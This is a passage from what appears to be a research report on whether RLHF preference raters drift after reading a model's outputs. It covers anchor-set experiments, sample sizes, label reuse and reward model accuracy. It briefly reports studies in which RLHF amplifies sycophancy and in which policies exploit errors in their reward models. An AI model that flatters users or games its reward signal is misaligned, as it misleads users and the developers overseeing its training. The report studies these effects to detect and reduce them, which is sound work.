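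The same problem arises when a platform closes. Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, shut down on September 30, 2026, as *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported in August. The closure ended workers' accounts, but they may have continued the same kind of work elsewhere. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (In These Times), Krista Pawloski, who started on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later worked there full time, says workers had been moving to competing platforms. They had also found each other on Reddit and Facebook to exchange tips, although Amazon tried to keep them apart. The tips she mentions were about clients, but advice on how to label could spread the same way.

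Even perfect identifiers wouldn't show whether someone new to rating has already used the developer's product. Some may have used it for years, since Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. Identifiers also wouldn't show whether a returning account's labels reflect its owner's judgment, and they may not. Contractors told Cox that employers regularly dismiss people for letting AI do the work, and one person who had rated for several companies admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Such labels are bad data, but they don't carry the rater's taste.

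### AI judges and memory

Chalkidis describes a general move from human-curated data towards model-generated data, including preferences. Google's contractor GlobalLogic has looked into using its raters' data to automate their work, according to internal material reviewed by WIRED and summarised in Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*.

A judge model with fixed weights, whose prompt contains only the instructions and the responses to compare, starts every call in the same state. Judging 10,000 confident answers does not make it more likely to prefer the next one. Nothing carries over through the rater's memory, so the second of the four conditions fails for that channel.

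A judge model regains memory if the developer puts earlier judgments into its prompt or keeps training it on recent data. Logging the judge's version and full prompt with every label would show whether either happened. A judge trained on human labels can also preserve the preferences of people who had already adapted to an earlier policy, long after those people have left. A fixed judge makes the same mistakes in every round, which gives the policy more time to find them.

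### Keeping raters or replacing them

Returning raters know the guidelines, and the developer can check their past work. Replacing them takes training time and can lower quality. Bai and colleagues tried general and international workers from Mechanical Turk, and spot checks suggested that these workers' data was considerably worse than data from the experienced US workers the team otherwise used, though the team did not study this systematically.

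Ouyang and colleagues provide better evidence, which is more favourable to newcomers. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, to judge the finished models. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the contractors who had produced the training data, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by similar margins to the contractors. This gives no sign that new raters were noisier, although it was not a controlled trial of experience and people can agree on a wrong answer. Replacing raters is probably harder for the expert work of 2026. Katya's first project required an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for each task, which took hours, and a developer cannot easily replace a cardiologist every month.

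Collecting more labels can make up for any noise that newcomers add, but not for a taste that veterans share. If experienced raters pick the better response 75% of the time and newcomers 70%, a majority vote among newcomers needs about 1.75 times as many labels to be equally reliable. High agreement among veterans is hard to interpret because it could come from learning the guidelines or from picking up the same habit.

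A developer can also replace only some of the raters. If a random fraction *f* leaves before each round and everyone labels at the same rate, the average rater will eventually have worked in (1 − *f*)/*f* earlier rounds. Replacing a quarter of the raters each round leaves an average of three earlier rounds. Replacing half lowers the average to one but doubles the number of people to train. The first modest amount of rotation therefore reduces exposure the most, and full replacement is probably not worth the cost unless there is evidence that raters change quickly.

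The raters who leave should be chosen at random. If people who dislike the model's style quit sooner, or a vendor drops those who disagree with the majority, the average preferences in the pool will change even though no individual rater's preferences have. New raters should also stay out of the existing raters' chat channel until they have submitted some labels.

### One pool for several models

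Even with a return share of 100%, raters need not reward the model that changed them. In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues often used several RLHF models at once, and the two responses in a pair could come from different models. Nie and colleagues also drew some of the responses for comparison from a pool of models.

Other candidates then share in any gain to the extent that they resemble the candidate that caused it. Suppose candidate A has led the rater pool to prefer confident answers, which now score 0.4 points higher. A gives confident answers 90% of the time, so its average score rises by 0.36. A sibling that gives them 80% of the time gains 0.32 without having influenced the raters, so A's advantage over it is only 0.04. Against a cautious rival that gives them 10% of the time, A's advantage is 0.32. Candidates from the same round usually share a starting point and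 most of their training data, so the usual advantage is probably closer to 0.04.

Sharing also dilutes A's influence. If four candidates supply equal numbers of responses, only a quarter of the responses a rater reads come from A. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor's clients, so a taste that a rater acquires on one company's project could even benefit the other company's model.

A developer loses this protection if it gives each candidate its own team of raters and compares the teams' average scores, unless it also moves raters between candidates, as in context swapping. The records include the model behind each response, so a developer can check how much of each rater's earlier reading came from the candidate they are now judging.

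## Measuring whether raters change with what they have seen

Suppose a developer's raters choose the confident answer in 60% of pairs in January and in 65% in March. Seeing the model's answers may have led them to prefer confidence, but a change this large can have other causes. Raters improve with practice, and they get tired. The developer may have rewritten the guidelines or hired new people. The two answers in a pair can also become harder to tell apart as models improve.

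This is why Bai and colleagues could only suggest that workers' higher expectations had helped bring their models' scores closer together. They had changed their sampling method at the same time, and if workers had simply become equally strict towards every answer, the effect would have cancelled out in the comparisons. Higher expectations could still narrow the gaps between scores if they made workers less reliable at telling weak models apart, for instance because both answers now looked poor and workers picked almost at random.

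### How much judgments change without a model

Practice can shift judgments within minutes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, and people answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 51.9% in the later ones. They had not seen any AI output.

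*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found a related pattern among crowdworkers who scored machine translations. A worker's score for one translation depended slightly on their score for the previous one. Among reliable workers, this influence shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a batch of 100. Practice does not always improve accuracy, though. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds grew more familiar with the criteria but did not clearly judge better.

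Fatigue and learning can be hard to tell apart. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person did at least three sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, in random order. On these, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some people also relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which. Nobody in the study saw a model's output, so the study gives a baseline for how much answers vary without that exposure.

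Preferences between chatbot responses seem at least as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged the same stored pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. The overall inconsistency rate of 32% is in line with the top of the range for kidney choices, since someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

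Other kinds of judgment are somewhat steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw 24 of the pairs again, they gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores each person gave on similar prompts in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. The scores were at least 15 points apart in a fifth of the prompt pairs. Some of those gaps may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

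Raters can change their answers without having drifted. If each choice is a fresh draw from a stable preference, a third of the answers may change while the share choosing a given option stays at 60%. A test for drift has to detect a change in that share.

### An experiment with a fixed set of answers

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against annotator drift. An anchor set can serve as such a task. It is a fixed set of response pairs that raters judge again at intervals. Since the pairs stay the same, harder comparisons cannot explain a change in the results, and neither can new staff if the same people rate every time. Practice, fatigue and new guidelines still can. To separate these from exposure to a model, a developer also needs random assignment and a group that doesn't see the model:

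1. Choose about 50 pairs in which one answer is confident and the other cautious, but both give the same advice. Raters should be split roughly 60 to 40, because a pair that nearly everyone judges alike leaves little room for change. Add some pairs that differ in other ways, in case the model changes a taste that nobody thought of.
2. Have every rater judge the anchor set.
3. Assign each rater at random to compare outputs of model A, outputs of model B or answers written by people. All three groups work for the same number of hours under the same guidelines.
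4. Have everyone judge the anchor set again straight afterwards and once more several weeks later.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Raters had read | Chose the confident answer before | Just after | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| Model B | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Neither | 60% | 62% | 62% |

The raters who read neither model moved by 2 points, so practice or something else common to all the groups could explain that much of the change in each group. Model A added 5 points to that, and model B added 1. Weeks later, 2 of A's 5 points remained. The 4-point gap between A and B matters most for selection, because an effect that both models have equally gives neither an advantage.

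Leaving out the group that saw neither model would make the results much harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised trial, all participants used a chatbot, and on average they became less lonely. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the change of season as the cause.

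*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) has the closest existing design to an anchor set. The same people rated AI-generated ideas in two waves, with one control idea included in both. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea from their later ratings. This corrects for a rater becoming stricter about everything, but not for a rater coming to like a feature that the control idea lacks. A single idea is also a noisy measure of a person's standards, which is a reason to use 50 pairs.

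*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their grading criteria as they read a model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this is a genuine change in their criteria and how much is a response to those particular outputs. An anchor set could also help answer this question, because if people are only responding to those outputs, their judgments of unrelated anchor pairs should stay the same.

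Each rater should see the anchor pairs in a different random order, with the left and right answers swapped at random, because one item can affect how a rater judges the next. Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. In two yes-or-no tasks, workers instead tended to avoid repeating their last label. These findings transfer well to paid raters, who do very similar work. This influence of one item on the next could distort ratings just after exposure, but it would be long gone weeks later.

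Raters would also have to avoid both models between the last two ratings. Otherwise, continued exposure would affect the final rating, which is meant to measure how long the effect of earlier exposure lasts. A developer can move contractors to other work for a few weeks, but it can't control which chatbots they use at home. Random assignment should spread that use evenly across the groups, but the use may still hide part of the difference between them.

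### How many raters it takes

The usual formula for the number of independent labels in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of labels that favour the confident answer in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 65% from 60% takes about 1,470 independent labels per group.

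Labels from the same rater are not independent. Someone who likes caveats will tend to choose the cautious answer in pair after pair. If each rater gives *m* labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of labels grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,060 labels, or 101 raters. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

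| Correlation between one rater's labels | Raters needed per group, with 50 labels each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 0.03 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 101 |
| 0.10 | 173 |

The within-person correlation for preference raters is unknown, but an annotation experiment gives a rough guide. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier data when planning the study in *Bias in the Loop*, in which each person would check ten tables. If that reflects ten labels per person, the correlation is about 0.03. Opinions about style may well be more consistent within a person than readings of a table, so 0.05 seems a reasonable assumption.

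Collecting more labels from each rater helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, detecting a five-point change takes at least 73 raters per group, however many pairs they judge. A core pool of 20, like Anthropic's in 2022, split into two groups of ten with 50 labels per rater, would detect such a change only about one time in seven. It would miss even a change as large as Ruth's, from 50% to 60%, more often than not.

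These figures are for a comparison of the final ratings alone. A developer can get a more precise estimate by analysing how much each rater has changed since the start, which removes initial differences in taste. Suppose that 32% of a rater's answers change between sessions even without any effect, as in the three-day repeat test, and that each rater judges 50 pairs. Detecting a five-point effect would then take about 40 raters per group if all raters' underlying tastes otherwise shifted by the same amount. It would take about 100 if individual raters also drifted differently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten raters per group would be enough only if each judged about 200 pairs and nobody drifted individually, which is unlikely.

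An experiment with three groups of 101 needs 303 raters to finish, so the developer must recruit more than that. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more sessions. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit about 920 people. Contractors with steady work would presumably be more likely to stay. The developer should still compare dropout between the groups, since people who dislike model A's style may be more likely to leave its group.

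A large company could easily afford the labels. Having 303 raters judge 50 pairs three times takes about 45,000 labels, while Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. A small, stable pool is probably the greater obstacle.

### Looking for change in existing records

A developer can begin by auditing the labels it already has. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such an audit, based on three definitions. A *rater state shift* is a systematic and lasting change in a rater's condition during the work. It becomes a *rater state confound* when it affects the recorded labels. *Correlated rater state bias* occurs when raters who share working conditions shift together.

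If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters in the shifted state, and the shift changes their chance of preferring some kind of answer by δ, then the overall share of labels for that kind of answer changes by *f*δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from shifted raters and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall share changes by 3 points.

Correlation between raters doesn't change those 3 points but makes them harder to measure. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. An anchor experiment would have the same difficulty if the developer gave model A to one vendor's staff and model B to another's. The developer should instead randomly assign individual raters to the models within each vendor.

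In the audit, the analyst compares labels with any recorded working conditions, such as the share of recent prompts that were distressing, session length and the gaps between judgments. The analyst also checks for sudden changes when the developer introduces new guidelines or a new model. If the labels stay stable after the analyst accounts for topic, model version and guidelines, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

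A developer could apply the same method to the number of a model's responses that each rater had read. However, the raters who have read the most have also had the most practice and have chosen to stay. Records could show a pattern worth testing, but they could not separate the effect of reading the responses from these other causes the way random assignment does.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained strain will increasingly favour answers that comfort and validate the user. They offer a hypothesis and a plan but have not measured an effect. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say nobody has directly measured some quantities, including the correlation between preference raters. Testing the link between exposure and preference requires records of individual raters, which only developers and their vendors have. The existing evidence of strain comes mainly from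 content moderators, who see far more violent and abusive material than most people comparing chatbot answers.

### What exposure does within one session

No published study appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to different language models and then tracked how they judged the same answers over several weeks. The closest experiments test whether people pick up a tendency from an AI system in a single session.

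In the next stage of their faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on the first group's slightly biased answers. The classifier exaggerated the bias and called about 65% of the sets "more sad". A new group of 50 people first judged faces without seeing the classifier's answers and said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers drifted toward the classifier's, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Initial answers did not change significantly when people saw other people's answers instead.

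This is strong evidence that repeated exposure can change how people judge new cases, but it applies only partly to paid raters. The participants saw each set of faces for half a second, so they had little information, and the AI was answering the same question they were. A rater normally has time to think and reads the model's responses without seeing how the model would rank them.

Another of their experiments is closer to rating because people saw only a model's outputs. In it, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, some of them looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, each for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. This group chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that looked at abstract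 patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the difference between the two changes is about 7 points. A rater who reads thousands of confident answers could similarly come to see confidence as normal, but might not prefer it.

Exposure can also make people better judges. In a task where people estimated the direction of moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. If a model's answers are good, some of the change in its raters may be improved judgment, which a developer would want to keep.

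Beck and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of exposure. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, which made no detectable difference to how well people checked the next seven. Participants' general attitude to AI mattered more, and those who were more sceptical in a survey a week earlier caught more errors.

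The participants were crowdworkers doing a realistic annotation task, so the setting is closer to RLHF rating than judging faces or dots is. But the result is weak evidence about months of rating, because participants saw three examples rather than hundreds, the figures had correct answers, and everything took place in one sitting. The experiment also tested trust in an AI's suggestions rather than taste in its writing. The result does make it less likely that a few early outputs are enough to set a rater's standards. However, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgments depended on the order in which they saw the items, so early items may matter in other ways.

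### How long the effects last

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the changes outlasted the session, and they call for research on this. The best follow-up data come from persuasion experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models instructed to argue for a political position talked with UK adults for nine minutes on average. In the experiment with a follow-up, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

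More recent work found less persistence, though the follow-up period may have been longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when participants were contacted again in September 2026. In a separate fundraising experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

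If an effect fades by the same proportion each week and falls to 40% of its original size in a month, about 80% of it is left after one week. Most of the effect would then last from one round to the next if rounds were weekly, as at Anthropic in 2022, but less than half would if they were monthly. The figure after a week could be lower than 80%, because effects on attitudes may fade fastest at the start.

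We can't assume that effects on raters would be the same size. The models in these experiments were trying to persuade people about a single issue, whereas a model in RLHF training usually has no instruction to change its raters, who read its responses to judge them. But persuasion experiments test one short conversation, while a contractor may read the same model's responses for months, so new exposure can arrive before the effect of earlier exposure has faded.

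Trials of companion-like AI give some idea of what repeated exposure adds. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes separate studies of single and repeated exposure to a model adjusted to encourage a closer or more distant relationship with the user. A single exposure had no significant effect on people's demand for AI companionship a month later. By the end of the studies, people with repeated exposure wanted more AI companionship than people with a single exposure. The researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

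*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found a narrower effect. For three weeks, participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games, usually for at least ten minutes a day. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Even daily exposure can change one trait without changing closely related ones, so an anchor set that tests only confidence could miss a change in raters' taste for warmth or length.

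The results of these trials transfer poorly to contractors, who are paid to compare answers and have little reason to become attached to the model that wrote them. The results may be more relevant to people who use a chatbot every day and whose reactions serve as feedback.

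## Following changed labels into the next reward model

Stored labels can remain after the rater no longer has the preferences that produced them, so how long an influence lasts in training depends on both which labels the developer keeps and what the rater remembers.

### From a label to the next policy

Suppose that in round three Ruth goes back to choosing the confident answer half the time, perhaps because she spent a few weeks on other work. Her labels from round two still favour it by six to four. A reward model that fits those labels exactly gives the confident answer a lead of 0.41 points.

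A lead of that size can change a policy a great deal. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give the formula for the policy that maximises the score minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here ∝ means "proportional to", π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. A lead of 0.41 points multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(0.41/β). Suppose the starting policy is confident in 20% of its answers and the reward model otherwise scores all answers alike. The best policy is then confident in 27% of its answers if β is 1, and in 94% if β is 0.1. Training usually moves the policy toward this optimum but stops well short of it.

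Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for answers that agree with whatever the user seems to believe. To a first approximation, training makes a policy agree with users more if, among the answers the starting policy already gives, those that agree score higher on average than the others. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration. The mechanism starts from a bias in the raters' preferences, whatever its source, so it should work just as well on a bias that the raters picked up from the model.

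None of this rewards the policy for having changed Ruth. The round-two reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. The next reward model may reflect how the new answers affect her, but it doesn't exist yet, and when it does, it will score each response on its text alone.

### How much of the past to keep

The developer's first decision is which labels to reuse. Suppose Ruth contributes the same number of labels each round and chooses the confident answer 50% of the time in round one, 60% in round two and 50% from then on. The confident answer's lead in the reward model is then as follows:

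| Labels used | Round two | Round three | Round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| All, with equal weight | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| All, with half the weight for each round of age | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If the developer keeps only the newest labels, the reward model fully reflects Ruth's new taste for as long as she has it. Keeping all the labels halves the effect at first, but some of it remains four rounds after she has abandoned that taste.

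Discounting old labels by age is a compromise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies it to direct preference optimisation, multiplying each label's weight by a constant below one for every step of its age. Standard training gives outdated labels the same weight as fresh ones, so a change in preferences looks like noise. The tests simulated drift in existing datasets, for instance by switching the source of the labels from one reward model to another, suddenly or gradually. Discounting did much better than standard training when preferences drifted and about equally well when they didn't.

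Son and colleagues take people's current preferences as the target. That makes sense if those preferences changed because people learned something, but less so if the model changed them. Discounting older labels would then bring the influenced preferences into training sooner and give less weight to the labels that show what people wanted before.

Old reward models can also preserve a taste. If the developer trains a separate reward model on each round's labels and averages the three models' scores in round three, the confident answer leads by (0 + 0.41 + 0)/3, or about 0.14 points. Pooling the labels gives almost the same lead.

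The last decision is where to start the policy in each round. In an example with β = 1 again, the confident answer leads by 0.41 points in two successive rounds and has no lead in the third. A developer who restarts from the original policy each time gets confident answers 27%, 27% and 20% of the time. A developer who continues from the latest policy, and measures the penalty from there, gets 27%, 36% and 36%. The continued policy gives confident answers more often while they score higher, then keeps the same rate because the new scores don't favour the alternative. It can therefore keep a style after the raters, labels and reward model have all stopped favouring it.

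### Four rounds with a judge that never changes

Wolf and colleagues compared these choices over four rounds of simulated RLHF. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each round, a fixed judge with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and also gave the policy its true score.

The reward models came closer to the judge with each round, but the gains flattened after the third. Pooling all the labels worked best, though by round four the pooled set was four times as large as any single batch. Sampling from every round while keeping the total number of labels constant was only slightly better than using the newest labels. This suggests that pooling helped mainly because it provided more data, as Wolf and colleagues also explain. If so, a developer worried about old labels could get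 much of the same benefit by buying more new ones.

Averaging reward models did no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models in a follow-up test gained more from being combined. Restarting the policy was the most reliable option. When training continued from the latest policy, policies that had learned to exploit errors in their reward model did not recover, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. When the latest policy was blended with its starting point, scores improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

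These results can't test rater drift, because the simulated rater never changes. All four batches reflect the same standard, so an old label is as valid as a new one. With human raters, pooling could mix several standards. The experiment is good evidence about reward model errors and favours pooling to reduce them, but a developer whose raters have changed might do better with fresh labels. Restarting the policy should help with both reward model errors and rater drift.

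Dong and colleagues' open recipe for repeated training has the same limitation. It adds each round's labels to all the earlier ones, and it uses a preference model instead of human raters because most open-source projects can't afford them. It would not be hard to make such a judge change between rounds. An experimenter could raise its score for confident answers after each round in proportion to how many it had just scored, then test which way of reusing data is least affected.

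### Why reward models do worse on new batches

A developer might look for drift in human raters by testing an old reward model on new labels. If the model's accuracy falls, the raters may have changed, but there are other explanations.

In each of their weekly rounds, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and new policies instead of continuing to train the old ones. Their final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between responses from the initial model, 70% between responses that an early reward model had picked from several candidates, and 67% between responses from the weekly RLHF models. They concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart.

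That explanation is enough to account for the numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model is right only 74% of the time when the two responses in each pair are 1.05 points apart, and 67% of the time when they are 0.71 points apart. The reward model also had less weekly data to learn from, with 22,000 comparisons against 44,000 and 52,000 in the other two sets. Changes in the workers could have contributed, but the accuracies alone don't indicate that they did.

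To test whether the weekly rounds helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on comparisons from the initial model and another on the same number of comparisons drawn from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain this preference, but familiarity might, since some of the judges may have become used to the weekly models' style by then.

Nie and colleagues provide a more detailed record for Meta's social chatbots. They trained a new reward model after each of four batches of labels in late 2024, using all the data so far, and tested every model on every batch. These are the results for "static" labels, for which annotators judged responses at the end of stored conversations:

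| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The November model scored 0.619 on the next static batch, and retraining raised this to 0.742. On the interactive batch, for which annotators chatted with the characters themselves, retraining raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669. Guessing would score 0.5, so the November model had learned very little that applied to the new interactive labels.

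Two results in the table are evidence against a steady change in the annotators' taste. The September model performs about equally badly on the October, November and December batches, whereas gradual drift should make it worse each time. The December model also does as well on September's labels as the September model did. If annotators had reversed their opinions about the same kinds of response, one reward model could not easily fit both batches. Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to their largely constant annotation guidelines. But a large reward model might also detect which batch a conversation came from and learn separate preferences for each.

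The gap between batches has at least three possible causes:

- **Prompts.** Users may bring up different topics or create different characters. In Meta's case, a prompt also includes the earlier conversation, which contains replies from previous versions of the model.
- **Responses.** A new policy writes answers that the old reward model has never seen. Dong and colleagues note that, during the training that Bai and colleagues describe, responses became on average more than e²⁵ times as probable as under the starting policy, a factor of about 70 billion.
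- **Raters.** The annotators, their tastes or their instructions may have changed. After emoji use shot up in versions 11 and 12 of its chatbot, Meta revised its guidelines to bring it down, which could change the labels without any change in taste.

There is separate evidence that changes in the responses matter. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model on the existing labels, but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current output and led to a higher final reward. Because the method uses no new labels, raters can't have caused the part of the error that it removes.

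Meta's test of fresh prompts isolates a different cause, the age of the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on users, the copy with fresh prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all, and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used it. Prompt age can therefore make a substantial difference even when the starting model is the same.

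A style can also carry over from old conversations without any influence from raters. In another of Meta's experiments, the researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Someone who saw only the rise in emojis might wrongly conclude that annotators had come to like them.

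### Labels that separate the causes

A developer can separate these causes by having an anchor set rated again at intervals and changing one thing at a time. The reward model should not have been trained on any of the pairs in the set. In the example below, the first and last figures are close to the November model's static scores, but the two middle figures are invented.

| Test of the November reward model | Accuracy | Likely reason for the drop from the row above |
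|---|---|---|
| Old pairs with their original labels | 72% | – |
| Old pairs with new labels from current raters | 70% | Raters or guidelines |
| Old prompts with the new policy's responses | 65% | Responses |
| New prompts with the new policy's responses | 62% | Prompts |

Here, changes in the raters or their instructions account for at most 2 of the 10 points. The split is approximate because the causes can interact and changing the order of the steps would give somewhat different figures. Random inconsistency shouldn't matter much, because over many pairs the new labels should be about as predictable as the old ones.

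If the old pairs show a drop, the developer can ask newcomers to label those pairs under the current guidelines. If the newcomers' choices match the original labels and the veterans' do not, the guidelines are probably not the cause. Separating the effect of exposure to the model from that of ordinary practice still requires the kind of randomised experiment described earlier.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal drift, or even rise because of it. Suppose that for every pair, a reward model predicts a 60% chance that raters will choose the confident answer. If raters go from choosing it 60% of the time to 65%, the model's accuracy also rises from 60% to 65%, because the model always favors that answer. The developer should therefore also compare predicted and actual rates for each feature of interest. In this example, the comparison would reveal the drift, because the model still predicts 60%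 when the actual rate is 65%.

### A loop that amplifies a taste

A small change in raters can grow over several rounds even though no policy gains from having caused it. Let *f* be the share of the policy's answers that have some feature, such as a confident tone, and let *w* be the number of points that raters' taste for it adds to an answer's score. In each round, raters read the policy's answers and their taste grows by 0.1 times *f*. The developer then retrains the reward model on their newest labels, and training raises *f* by half of the new *w*:

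$$w_{k+1} = w_k + 0.1 f_k, \qquad f_{k+1} = f_k + 0.5\,w_{k+1}$$

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real raters. Starting from *w* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.20, the loop goes as follows:

| Round | Taste *w* | Share *f* | Share *f* if raters never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

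Changes in the raters account for about 7 percentage points of the 22-point rise. The rest would have happened anyway, because the raters liked the feature from the start and the developer kept training on that preference.

If the developer restarts the policy from *f* = 0.20 in every round, the share reaches 0.29 after three rounds, compared with 0.25 if the raters never change. Restarting cuts the effect of the raters' change from about 7 percentage points to about 4. Pooling the labels from all three rounds makes less difference, lowering a continued policy's share from 0.42 to 0.40.

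Later policies produce more of what earlier ones led raters to like, so the loop amplifies the taste. It does not select for influence, because the same *w* applies to every version of the policy that training could move towards in a given round.

### Where repeated retraining leads

The theory of performative prediction describes such loops more generally. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes retraining in these settings as a two-step cycle in which the developer optimises the model and deploying it then shifts the data.

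Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it produces.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction affects the coin, so the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. A developer who starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and ends up at 0.25. The model then predicts heads 75% of the time, which is the true probability. But a model that predicts 83% has a lower expected squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. Its prediction is too high, since the true probability is then only 77%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore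 easier to predict.

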